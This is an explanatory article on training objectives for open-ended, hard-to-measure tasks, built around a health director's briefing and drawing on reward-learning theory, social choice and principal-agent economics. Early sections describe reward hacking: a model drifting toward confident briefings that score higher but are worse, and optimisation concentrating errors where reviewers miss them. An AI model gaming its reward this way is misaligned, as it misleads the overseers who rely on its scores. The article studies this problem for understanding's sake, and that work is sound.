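# Learning objectives for open-ended tasks where performance is hard to measure or define

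## What makes a task hard to turn into a training signal?

Machine learning builds computer systems without developers writing out their behaviour by hand. Developers choose a quantity that a computer can calculate, such as the share of photographs a system labels correctly or the number of games it wins, and an algorithm adjusts the system to improve it. This works best when the quantity is easy to calculate and nearly everyone accepts it as a measure of success, as with winning at Go or writing a program that passes its tests. Much valuable work has no such measure. No formula identifies good advice, a promising line of research or a sound policy, and the people who ask for such work often cannot tell whether they have received it. Developers still train language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, to do this work, so they need an objective to train them on. Research on learning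 objectives for open-ended tasks studies which objectives they can use and what goes wrong when an objective differs from what people want.

Suppose the director of a county health department has a month to decide whether to pay for a fall-prevention programme for older residents, and she asks a language model to read the research and write her a two-page briefing. She wants it to be accurate, to cover the studies that matter and to be candid about how weak some of them are. Above all, it should leave her better able to decide, which nobody knows how to measure.

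### How a score changes behaviour

A training signal is whatever number, label or comparison a learning algorithm uses to change a model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the family of methods that learn by trial and error, the signal is usually a number called the reward. The model receives a request, x. Its policy, the rule by which it chooses outputs, gives every possible response a probability, and the computer draws one response, y. A scoring procedure returns the reward r(x, y). The algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that responses with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely, and the loop starts again. Over many rounds this pushes up a single quantity:

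J(π) = E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from D and y drawn from π(· | x)

Here π is the policy, D is the collection of training requests, and E is the expected value, which is the average reward over requests from D and π's responses to them.

The formula has no term for what the designers want. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) represents this as Q(x, y), a hidden function that gives the real quality of a response. On a mathematics problem with a known answer, a verifier (a procedure that decides whether an output is correct) keeps r close to Q. No verifier exists for creative writing or summaries, so developers use an approximate evaluator instead. The average of Q is the intended objective, and J is a proxy objective, a measurable substitute for it.

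Suppose the model writes the director a cautious briefing half the time and a confident one the other half. If the scorer gives cautious briefings 0.6 and confident ones 0.8, J is 0.70. Training that increases the share of confident briefings to 90% raises J to 0.78. But if the true quality is 0.7 for cautious briefings and 0.4 for confident ones, average quality falls from 0.55 to 0.43. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score in ways that do not serve the intended objective.

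Choosing the reward so that this does not happen is the reward engineering problem. A formulation from 2016 makes the problem as easy as it reasonably can. An agent, A, acts in an environment and leaves a transcript of its actions. An evaluation turns the transcript into a reward between 0 and 1, and A learns to maximize that reward. The evaluation can use an overseer, H, any number of times, and by assumption H is smarter than A and makes good decisions. The problem is to design the evaluation so that A's best strategy for earning reward is also to make good decisions.

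Even if H is smarter than A, H may not be able to grade A's work reliably, because A knows things about its own action that H does not. For example, A can make a drawing by altering one existing picture, but H would have to check every picture in existence to be sure that the drawing is original. Similarly, a model writing a briefing can easily leave out an inconvenient trial, and even a far better epidemiologist would find the gap only by searching the literature again. H's grades are a safe target if H knows more than A about whether this particular output is good, which being smarter in general does not guarantee. It helps if H can see how A reached its answer, provided H can understand what it sees.

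### Closed questions and open-ended ones

Outside the thought experiment, the person asking usually knows less than whoever answers. *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, which Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, wrote after a 2019 talk, gives the example of a person with glasses who is considering laser eye surgery. Many experts could help, and some day machines could too, but suppose they aim only for a high score from this person. One expert advises against surgery because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another recommends it because it will pay for itself over ten years. A layperson has no good way to tell which answer is better, and so can't reliably reward it.

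In open-ended tasks, figuring out what it means to do well is a large part of the job. Stuhlmüller contrasts these tasks with closed ones. Counting the territory on the board determines the winner of a game of Go, but designing a great board game requires first working out what makes a game great. Similarly, records can show whether Bob bought a book, but whether it helped him depends on what he needed.

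Waiting for results seldom helps the person asking. In the talk, Stuhlmüller gave the example of choosing which charitable causes to support, where outcomes can take ten years or longer to appear and still need interpretation. The person could inspect the expert's reasoning instead, but people delegate because the expert knows more than they do. The health director faces both problems. She will not know for years how many hips the programme saved, and she asked for a briefing because she had no time to read the studies.

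### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and supervision

The term "open-ended" covers both the difficulty of defining success and the difficulty of recognising it, which more recent terms separate. Jan Leike, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that tasks lie on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adopts that spectrum and adds a second one for how easily humans can supervise a task. A crisp task has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about an output. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise because people judge the output well even though they cannot explain how. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of the output is systematically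 flawed.

*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test problems for AI, describes a practical test for crispness. Two experts read the task description, and each writes a program that checks solutions. If the task is well specified, any solution that passes one program will pass the other. The briefing would fail this test because one expert might check every figure against its source, another might check for a clear recommendation, and it is easy to write a briefing that passes only one program.

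| Task | Crisp or fuzzy | Supervision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a mathematical result | Crisp | Easy | A reader or a proof checker can test each step |
| Write code for an experiment | Mostly crisp | Mostly easy | Tests catch faults, but design choices need judgement |
| Say whether a photograph shows a bus | Fuzzy | Easy | People recognise a bus without a written rule |
| Judge what a research paper implies | Fuzzy | Hard | Experts disagree and can share the same mistake |
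| Write the director's briefing | Fuzzy, with crisp parts | Hard, apart from the facts | Citations are checkable, while balance and usefulness are not |

Nobody has written a satisfactory rule that turns pixels into "bus", but people label photographs of buses so reliably that their labels work as a training signal. Fuzziness alone therefore doesn't stop a task from providing a training signal. Bowkis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to writing. Their explanation for why models write well is that people can judge ordinary prose, so developers had a decent signal to train on. Some people instead take the good writing as a sign that skill on checkable tasks spreads to fuzzy ones, which is a stronger claim.

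Some tasks are hard to supervise even for experts. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, and a panel of them would have marked down a paper that denied it. Later experiments exposed the mistake, but a training run that takes its scores from such a panel has no later experiments to correct them.

In *Alignment is not solved*, a review of work at Anthropic, Leike writes that the company's researchers spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks, made little progress, and are unsure why. Their best guess is that extra reasoning does not help on the fuzzy tasks for which they have reliable labels, so methods that work by improving reasoning could not help. Leike is still fairly relaxed about this, because decisions that rest on research taste take up a small part of a researcher's time, and a model with poor taste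 can try many ideas and filter the results. The AI Security Institute's paper gives a reason for more concern, at least for research: tasks that look crisp contain many small judgement calls, such as which behaviours to test for and how to present a result, and these affect larger conclusions.

### Wei's five conditions

The AI researcher Jason Wei's "verifier's law", set out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. "Proportional" is loose here, since Wei gives no unit for verifiability. The evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei notes that a benchmark that is hard to grade would struggle to become popular, so this record provides little evidence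 about tasks that are hard to verify. *benchmarking real work*, a post about testing AI on software projects, argues that if hard-to-grade tasks rarely get into benchmarks, then benchmark scores probably overstate what models can do on long projects.

Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions, and the briefing has trouble with all of them, though not to the same degree.

Wei calls the first one "objective truth", meaning that everyone agrees on what a good solution is. Readers of the briefing will agree on how many people a trial enrolled, but not all of them will agree on whether the cost of the programme deserves one sentence or half a page. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes this as typical of open-ended requests, where many different outputs can be valid and a single output can satisfy some aspects of the request while missing others. A pass or fail grade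 doesn't show which aspects the output satisfied.

Verification should also be fast, which for Wei means a few seconds per solution. Wei gives essays as a counterexample, because checking every statement in one can take longer than writing it. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the developers of an AI system that writes long research reports, found that checking each argument and data point by hand was extremely laborious and often unreliable. Two pages are quicker to read than a long report, but the studies behind them take just as long to check. Judging whether the advice was good, beyond whether its facts were right, is more like Wei's example of a novel diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test.

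A task is also easier to turn into a training signal when many solutions can be verified at the same time. Training may require thousands of scored briefings, and few people are qualified to score them. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert-level reports, found that graders often need substantial knowledge of the field even when they have a detailed rubric, a written list of grading criteria. Using a judge model (a language model that grades other models' outputs) avoids the wait for human graders. But when models wrote the rubrics and did the grading in *Step-DeepResearch*, the results diverged from what human evaluators perceived.

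Wei's fourth condition is low noise, meaning that the result of the check should match the quality of the solution as closely as possible. The unreliable hand-checking counts against the briefing here too, and the reader's judgment may also vary with her mood or with whether she happens to know one of the studies.

Last, the reward should be continuous, so that it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem. It is easy to rank a briefing that invents its sources below one that does not. Ranking two competent briefings is much harder, and a model that already writes competently can learn only from differences of that kind. Wei acknowledges that most benchmarks also fail this condition, because their answers are either right or wrong, but notes that averaging over many examples gives a smooth score. Averaging works only if each answer can be reliably marked right or wrong.

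Wei observes that preparation can make a task easier to verify, as an answer key does for a mathematics contest or a set of test cases for a coding problem. Similarly, for each of the 50 report-writing tasks in *DEER*, an expert lists in advance what an adequate report should contain, as statements that a grader can check directly. The expert then does much of the work once per task instead of at every grading. For the briefing, such a list would help a grader notice a missing trial if the expert knew of the trial, but it would be less help in grading a sound argument that the expert had not thought of.

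### Attempts that nobody can repeat

A task can meet Wei's conditions and still be hard to train on. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks why AI had been slow to learn to use ordinary websites and applications, even though it is easy to verify success, such as whether an item was ordered. He argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way each time. A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a software project, but if they all went through Amazon's checkout, the company would detect and block them. Developers can build imitation websites, but this took a lot of labour when Patel wrote the essay. He expected quick progress once AI could build faithful copies itself.

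An election, a court case or a new business runs once, over months or years, and nobody can copy it or rerun it with one choice changed to find out which choice mattered. This makes training difficult because current models need vastly more examples than people do. The argument is about how models learn now and doesn't imply that expert-level AI is far off. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* reports that, by November 2026, Patel expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

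Only part of the briefing task can be repeated in training. A model can write the two-page briefing a thousand times for very little money, but the director makes her decision once, in one county. No one will see what would have happened if she had read a different version, so training can't compare the versions by their effect on the outcome, which is what the briefing was meant to improve.

### Undefined, unobserved and misjudged success

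A task can lack a good reward for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies. Success may be undefined. It may be defined but take too long or too many resources to observe. Or an evaluator may observe the output but judge it with a consistent bias.

Part of this division appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which distinguishes a designer who specifies the wrong objective from one who knows the right objective, or can at least ask someone to judge, but cannot check against it often. For example, if an office-cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can earn the reward by covering the mess up, so the designer has specified the wrong objective. The second problem arises when the robot must decide whether to throw away a stray object. The office workers could tell it, but it cannot ask them about every sweet wrapper.

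Success goes unobserved mainly because observing it would be too slow, expensive or dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, an April 2026 note by Charlie Griffin of the AI Security Institute, illustrates the danger with drug testing. Giving a drug to patients provides the most direct feedback, but if the drug fails, the patient is already dead. Experiments in a petri dish are safe but may not reflect what happens in a body. Some fuzzy tasks avoid this problem because they eventually affect something measurable. A document on company culture is hard to grade, for example, but a firm can track its profits. In some scientific cases, the wait is very long and early measurements are misleading. Patel points out in *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, that Copernicus's model of circular orbits around the sun was less accurate than the Earth-centred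 model it eventually replaced. Rewarding predictive accuracy at the time would have trained astronomers to keep the Earth at the centre.

For misjudged success, collecting more judgements does not help, and a little statistics shows why. Let n readers score the same briefing, and let reader i give the score

rᵢ = Q + b + εᵢ

where Q is the real quality, b is an error that all the readers share, and εᵢ is that reader's own random error, independent of the others, with mean zero and variance σ². The average of the n scores has variance σ²/n, so a hundred readers give a much steadier number than four. It is a steady estimate of Q + b, however many readers there are. If health officials as a group trust a confident tone more than they should, b is larger for confident briefings, and training will find that out. Bowkis and colleagues draw the general conclusion that approval does not establish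 correctness on such tasks, and that optimising for approval concentrates a model's remaining errors among those its reviewers are least likely to catch. The remedy has to be a better judge. Methods that help people supervise work they could not judge well unaided go by the name of scalable oversight.

Undefined success is the hardest of these problems to solve with more resources. If the director could see, and read without error, a perfect record of the next ten years in her county both with and without the programme, she would know how many falls it prevented, what it cost and which clinic lost its funding to pay for it. She would still have to decide how many prevented broken hips would justify losing a clinic, and whether a briefing that overstated the evidence was good if it happened to steer her to the better choice.

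## Why can an open-ended goal not simply be written as an objective function?

If the director decides how many prevented fractures are worth a clinic, puts the number into a formula and trains on it, the approach may still fail for four reasons. Her goal may have a structure that no reward can reproduce. The people who judge the briefings may disagree. A score for progress may lead a search away from the goal. The evidence about what was right may come decades too late.

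### Goals that no reward expresses

Reinforcement learning relies on the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. If this is true, a reward function for the director's goal exists, and the only problem is finding it.

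*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. It treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are records of everything an agent observed and did, and over lotteries between histories. A Markov reward, one that depends only on the agent's latest experience, can reproduce those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new. In the table below, A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, and the last column applies the axioms to the briefing.

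| Axiom | Requirement | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B, or B ≽ A, or both | Refusing either to rank a lost clinic against prevented fractures or to call them equal |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Preferring short briefings to thorough ones, thorough to lively, and lively to short |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, never changes which is better | "As readable as possible, with at most one error on average" |
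| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | "No gain in readability justifies any risk of an invented source" |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting a step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 | "Argue one side and then the other, in either order" |

If the preferences satisfy all five, the value u of a history that starts with step t and continues as h is

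u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount on what follows. This is the kind of sum that reinforcement learning maximises.

An ordinary instruction can easily violate the independence axiom. Suppose briefing A is fairly readable and has one error, while briefing B is very readable and has two. The instruction in the table rules out B, so A is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the director gets the chosen briefing or a dull one with no errors. The lottery with B averages one error, which the instruction allows, and it is more readable than the lottery with A. B is now the better choice, even though the dull briefing is the same in both lotteries. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent maximises one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit.

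Completeness is the axiom the director is most likely to reject. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward cannot encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. Two values are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equal, and incommensurable if no common scale measures both. The director will eventually choose between the programme and the clinic because she has a deadline, but that doesn't mean she has an exchange rate between hips and clinics that she would apply again next year. Designers can express more goals by using several reward numbers instead of one, but every goal they gain breaks at least one of the axioms.

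The fifth axiom concerns what the reward is allowed to depend on. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some tasks, even a designer who knows which policies are acceptable can't write a Markov reward that makes a learner adopt one of them. One such task has two states and two actions, and the designer accepts only policies that take a different action in each state.

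A two-paragraph briefing can serve as an example. One paragraph should argue for the programme and the other against it, in either order. Let f₁ and a₁ be the rewards for arguing for and against in the first paragraph, and f₂ and a₂ the rewards in the second. Both balanced briefings should get the same top score, V:

f₁ + a₂ = a₁ + f₂ = V

Adding the two totals and rearranging gives

(f₁ + f₂) + (a₁ + a₂) = 2V

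The brackets now contain the scores of the two one-sided briefings. Those scores average V, so one of the two briefings must score at least as well as the balanced briefings, whatever numbers Alice picks.

The remedy is to make the reward for the second paragraph depend on the argument in the first. Language model developers usually score a complete response, which mostly removes this obstacle for a two-page briefing. The obstacle is more serious for an agent that works for months, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and a reward that depends on all of them is hard to learn.

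Abel and colleagues also tested how common inexpressible tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. They provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, but it requires Alice's complete list of acceptable policies and an exact description of Bob's environment. The director has no such list for briefings, and open-ended tasks in general lack the finished set of preferences that these theorems start from.

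### Raters who disagree

Suppose the three members of the director's board each rank three equally well-written briefings. The first briefing recommends funding the programme in full, the second recommends a small pilot and the third recommends not funding it.

| Board member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Fund | Pilot | Decline |
| Ben | Pilot | Decline | Fund |
| Chloe | Decline | Fund | Pilot |

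Each person's ranking is consistent. Chloe, for instance, would rather spend nothing, but she prefers "fund" to "pilot" because she thinks a pilot would be too small to teach the county anything. Yet Ana and Chloe prefer "fund" to "pilot", Ana and Ben prefer "pilot" to "decline", and Ben and Chloe prefer "decline" to "fund". These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. No score s can agree with all of them, because that would require s(fund) > s(pilot) > s(decline) > s(fund).

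The standard way to learn from human preferences fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses. It usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers y to z depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, analyze a cycle with the same two-thirds majorities. To predict a two-thirds majority, the model needs a reward difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three differences around the cycle would have to add up to about 2.08, but differences around any closed loop add up to zero. The model therefore fits this board best by giving all three briefings the same reward, which predicts a 50–50 split in every comparison.

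When there is no cycle, the model does produce a ranking, but it may not be the majority's. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research that treats reward learning as a voting rule. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda score, which is how often raters prefer a response to a randomly drawn alternative. The proof is short. At the best fit, a tiny change to any one reward makes no difference to the quality of the fit, and for each response y this condition becomes

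average over z of P(y ≻ z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is y's Borda score. The right side increases with r(y), so the response with the higher Borda score always gets the higher reward.

This can overrule a majority. Suppose three members of a five-person board rank the briefings "fund", "pilot", "decline", and the other two rank them "pilot", "decline", "fund". "Fund" beats each of its rivals by three votes to two, so its average share is 60%. "Pilot" gets 40% against "fund" but 100% against "decline", for an average of 70%, so the reward model puts "pilot" first. Without the "decline" briefing, "fund" would have come first.

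Choosing the pilot may be reasonable, since no one ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule picks broadly acceptable compromises, and they report the classic complaint that it favors bland answers over distinctive ones. The rule's dependence on which alternatives are present is harder to defend. Language models often generate many paraphrases of one answer, and these near-copies can change the rewards of other answers. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to responses that resemble many others, but someone then has to define similarity.

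Practical reward models use the same parameters to score every response, which causes further problems. A simple model of this kind can rank one response above another that every rater prefers. Dong and colleagues found that representing the responses in more detail loses less information but also exposes more preference cycles. In their tests, which included ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, an intermediate level of detail often fitted best.

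One alternative is to keep the pairwise comparisons and never convert them into a score for each response. Nash learning from human feedback looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a rater prefers a response from π to one from π′. For the board of five, the solution is to write the "fund" briefing every time. For the board of three, it is to write each briefing a third of the time, and raters prefer no other policy to this one in more than half of comparisons.

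Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and η measures how sharply their choices respond to differences in quality. For large η, the best achievable average satisfaction can be about η times what the Borda winner delivers, or possibly more. Nash learning guarantees that the best achievable average is at most about η/2 times what it delivers, and no method that uses one anonymous comparison per rater can guarantee better. Part of the loss is unavoidable because such comparisons don't record how much people care, so an evenly split board gives the same data whether its members are almost indifferent or feel strongly.

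Nash learning still maximises a number, but that number is a score for a whole policy rather than for each answer. Random variation between answers may be fine for a chatbot that serves millions of people, but the director makes one decision. Whichever briefing she gets, two of her three board members would have preferred the same alternative. She would probably be better served by seeing several answers side by side, which is another option in the survey.

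### Goals found along the way

Even if everyone agrees on a goal and can write it down, rewarding progress towards it can prevent a system from reaching it. Lehman and Stanley (2011) illustrate this in *Abandoning Objectives* with a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you first have to push them together, which looks like a step backwards. They call such intermediate steps "stepping stones", and argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the harder it is to write an objective that rewards them.

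Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from what the search has already produced. They tested it on simulated robots in mazes, using an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly copies and alters the highest-scoring of a population of neural networks. Each robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. In the objective-based version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal in a straight line, so dead ends near the goal scored well. In the novelty version, its score was

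ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

where x is the place where the robot finished and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest finishing places of other robots, both current ones and an archive of earlier ones. A robot earned a high score by finishing somewhere new. A third version selected robots at random.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
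| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not run |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many attempts as the objective-based search. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing robots at random. A simulated two-legged robot also walked farther after novelty search, averaging 4.0 metres compared with 2.9 metres after training for distance.

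These experiments show that a sensible-looking measure of progress can be worse than none, but not that the goal itself was hard to write down. "Finish within five units of this point" is a good definition of success, and the experimenters used it to decide when to stop. Distance along the corridors would probably have been a much better guide than distance through the walls, but calculating it requires knowing the route.

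Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that novelty must also be defined in a way that suits the problem. Defining it by a robot's finishing position worked well in a closed maze. When two outer walls were removed, robots could score as novel by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search lost almost all of its advantage. When robots were compared only by their distance from the goal, those in quite different places could look identical, and novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Similarly, a system rewarded for novel briefings could produce an endless supply of unusual layouts and odd opening sentences.

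Lehman and Stanley later helped make this objection themselves. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that formulas for novelty or interestingness are subject to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They asked a language model which tasks a person would find interesting and trained an agent on those. This improved learning in a simplified version of the game Minecraft with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely hard ones. But the boring tasks were mostly repeats, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, which are much easier to spot than a dull research question.

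Another proposal is to call something interesting if learning from it improves a model's performance. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) points out that whether this is reasonable depends on the objective function used to measure performance, so one must still choose an objective.

It may be possible to learn what people find interesting without defining it. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes a system in which a language model guides a search for new mathematical theories by writing short programs that score concepts. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) compared several measures with mathematicians' choices, such as which theorems they list as the main results of a file in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Given a listed and an unlisted theorem from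 the same field, the ratio of proof length to statement length ranked the listed one higher 69% of the time. A combination of features did so 78% of the time, and adding a language model's rating raised this to 81%.

No single formula captured interestingness, but a learned combination came fairly close, and its weights were largely the same for different groups of mathematicians. This is more promising for training than the failure of hand-written formulas suggests. However, the theorems were not written to score well, whereas a system trained on the score would be rewarded for doing so. Because the learned weights favour proofs that are long relative to their statements, the system could learn to pad its proofs.

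### Outcomes that arrive too late

In an essay on how scientists recognise progress, Dwarkesh Patel argues that the evidence needed to identify the better idea can take centuries to arrive. If the Earth moves around the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift against distant ones over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. Ancient critics of the astronomer Aristarchus rejected a sun-centred system because it implied such a shift. The shift exists, but it is so small that nobody measured it until 1838.

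Other criteria would not have helped much when Copernicus published his theory in 1543. It was less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system and no simpler. Copernicus disliked one of Ptolemy's devices, in which planets move uniformly around an off-centre point, and had to add extra circles to replace it. His theory did explain naturally why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and it implied the phases of Venus that Galileo saw in 1610. But Tycho Brahe's system, in which the sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the sun, implied both too.

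A rule based on past successes may not work either. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, by 43 arcseconds a century, so astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. But Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915. A reward for rescuing Newton's theory with a hidden planet would have favored the correct explanation for Uranus but the wrong one for Mercury. Failing to find Vulcan would not have settled the matter, because a Newtonian could reasonably have blamed a weak telescope, then a cloud of dust, then a magnetic field.

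Patel concludes that developers can't easily train AI to make big conceptual breakthroughs through repeated attempts and rewards. He proposes having many AI scientists, each stubbornly pursuing a different research programme, so that an idea isn't abandoned before it can be shown to work. This makes success less dependent on any one programme, but someone still has to decide how many programmes to support and for how long.

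Astronomers did, however, recognise the sun-centred system as the better theory and adopt it before the decisive evidence arrived in 1838. They used judgement and rules of thumb that, according to Patel, nobody understands well enough to write down. A model might acquire the same judgement from examples of how scientists reason.

Gangloff offers some support for this from mathematics. Features available as soon as someone proves a theorem predicted whether mathematicians would single it out, and adding data on how often later proofs used it barely changed the predictions. But the theorems mathematicians single out are not necessarily the ones that turn out to be fruitful. Most of the theorems in the study also belong to established fields, and a new result in an established field is easier to judge than a new framework such as Copernicus's.

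### Limits of principle and limits of cost

Some of these obstacles would remain even with unlimited data and computing power. No single score can reproduce a cycle of majority preferences, and no reward can represent a goal that treats values as incomparable or forbids giving up one value for any amount of another. Developers can ask the board to accept a lottery, or ask the director for an exchange rate between values that she only half believes in, but then they are training for a different goal.

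The two-paragraph problem is unsolvable in principle only if the reward must depend on one paragraph at a time. A reward that depends on the whole text avoids this limit, but it is more complicated and therefore harder to learn. Misleading measures of progress also make a task harder rather than impossible, since the maze had a clear goal and enough random attempts would eventually reach it. No one has proved that "interesting" can't be defined, and Gangloff's results suggest that more examples of human choices would help.

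The main problem with late outcomes is the delay. But anyone who has to train a model before the evidence comes in faces a limit in principle, because if two theories predict the same observations, no score for fitting those observations can distinguish them.

The director's most immediate problem is also the amount of work needed to state her preferences. Bowling and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm for building a reward from any preferences that satisfy their five axioms. To use it, she would have to say how she ranks the possible briefings and their consequences, including many that she could judge only after reading the studies herself.

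## What happens to the parts of a task that are not measured?

The director cannot state all her preferences, so she has to train on the ones she can state and check. A program can count how many relevant trials a briefing covers and compare the briefing's figures with the sources, but it can't easily check whether the briefing describes the trials' weaknesses candidly. Economists have studied the same problem in how employers set pay when they can measure only part of a job.

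### Paying for half of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder. Opponents thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill what the tests cover. Older economic models could not represent the opponents' argument because they gave the worker a single task with a single dimension.

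In the new model a principal, who delegates the work, hires an agent, who does it. The agent puts effort t₁ into an activity that the principal can measure and t₂ into one that she cannot. Her measurement is x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error, and she pays a wage of αx + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the rate of the bonus. The agent bears a private cost C(t₁, t₂) and raises each kind of effort until a little more costs as much as it pays:

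∂C/∂t₁ = α and ∂C/∂t₂ = 0

The second equation has a zero because the agent isn't paid for t₂. The agent still does some of it, since people enjoy work up to a point. But if effort on one activity makes effort on the other more tiring, a higher α reduces t₂. The principal can't pay for t₂ directly, so the only way to encourage it through pay is to lower α. If the activities instead helped each other, for example if drilling basic skills made it easier to teach reasoning, the bonus should be larger.

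The effect is strongest when the agent doesn't mind how his effort is divided between activities, because any bonus then draws all of it to the measured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home remodelling. A homeowner could pay a bonus for finishing on time, but she can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worth nothing without them. With a bonus, the contractor attends only to the deadline. With a fixed fee, he divides his effort as she asks, provided he is willing to do a moderate amount of work without a bonus. Among contracts that combine a fixed fee with a bonus for timeliness, the best one therefore sets the bonus to zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

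For the briefing, suppose the writer has ten units of effort. Let a be the effort spent on coverage and correct figures, which the director measures, and b the effort spent on candour and judgement, which she does not. The true value is

V = √a + √b, with a + b = 10

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, so an even split is best and gives the briefing a value of √5 + √5 = 4.47. If only √a earns a reward, all ten units go to a, and the value falls 29% to √10 + 0 = 3.16. The measured score rises 41%, from 2.24 to 3.16, so someone who watches only the score sees an improvement.

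More precise measurement would not help, because the score in this example already measures a without error. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, shows that when pay depends on something other than the principal's objective, the contract generally falls short of the best possible one, even for an agent who is indifferent to risk. How far short depends on the relationship between the measure and the objective. A later paper, Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), describes performance measures by the two properties in its title. Risk is variation in the measure that the agent can't control. Distortion is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises the objective, and like a bias that all readers share, it survives averaging. (A score that covers everything but contains random error causes a different problem, which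 depends on how hard training pushes the score.)

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) recounts an example of distortion in which a car repair shop pays mechanics for each completed repair. The shop can count repairs accurately, but the mechanics start telling customers that they need repairs they don't need. In a review of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) predicts that employers will seldom use explicit performance pay in complex jobs, where workers have many ways to shift their effort.

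### Why optimisation removes what the proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, move the problem from employees to machines. A person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only some of them. The model makes three main assumptions:

- The person's utility U increases with every attribute.
- The attributes share limited resources. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and C increases with every attribute, so less of one always leaves room for more of another.
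- The proxy increases with each attribute it names, does not depend on the others, and the robot pushes it as high as it can go.

Each attribute also has a minimum value. According to the first theorem, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum if the robot's changes bring the world toward a fixed state.

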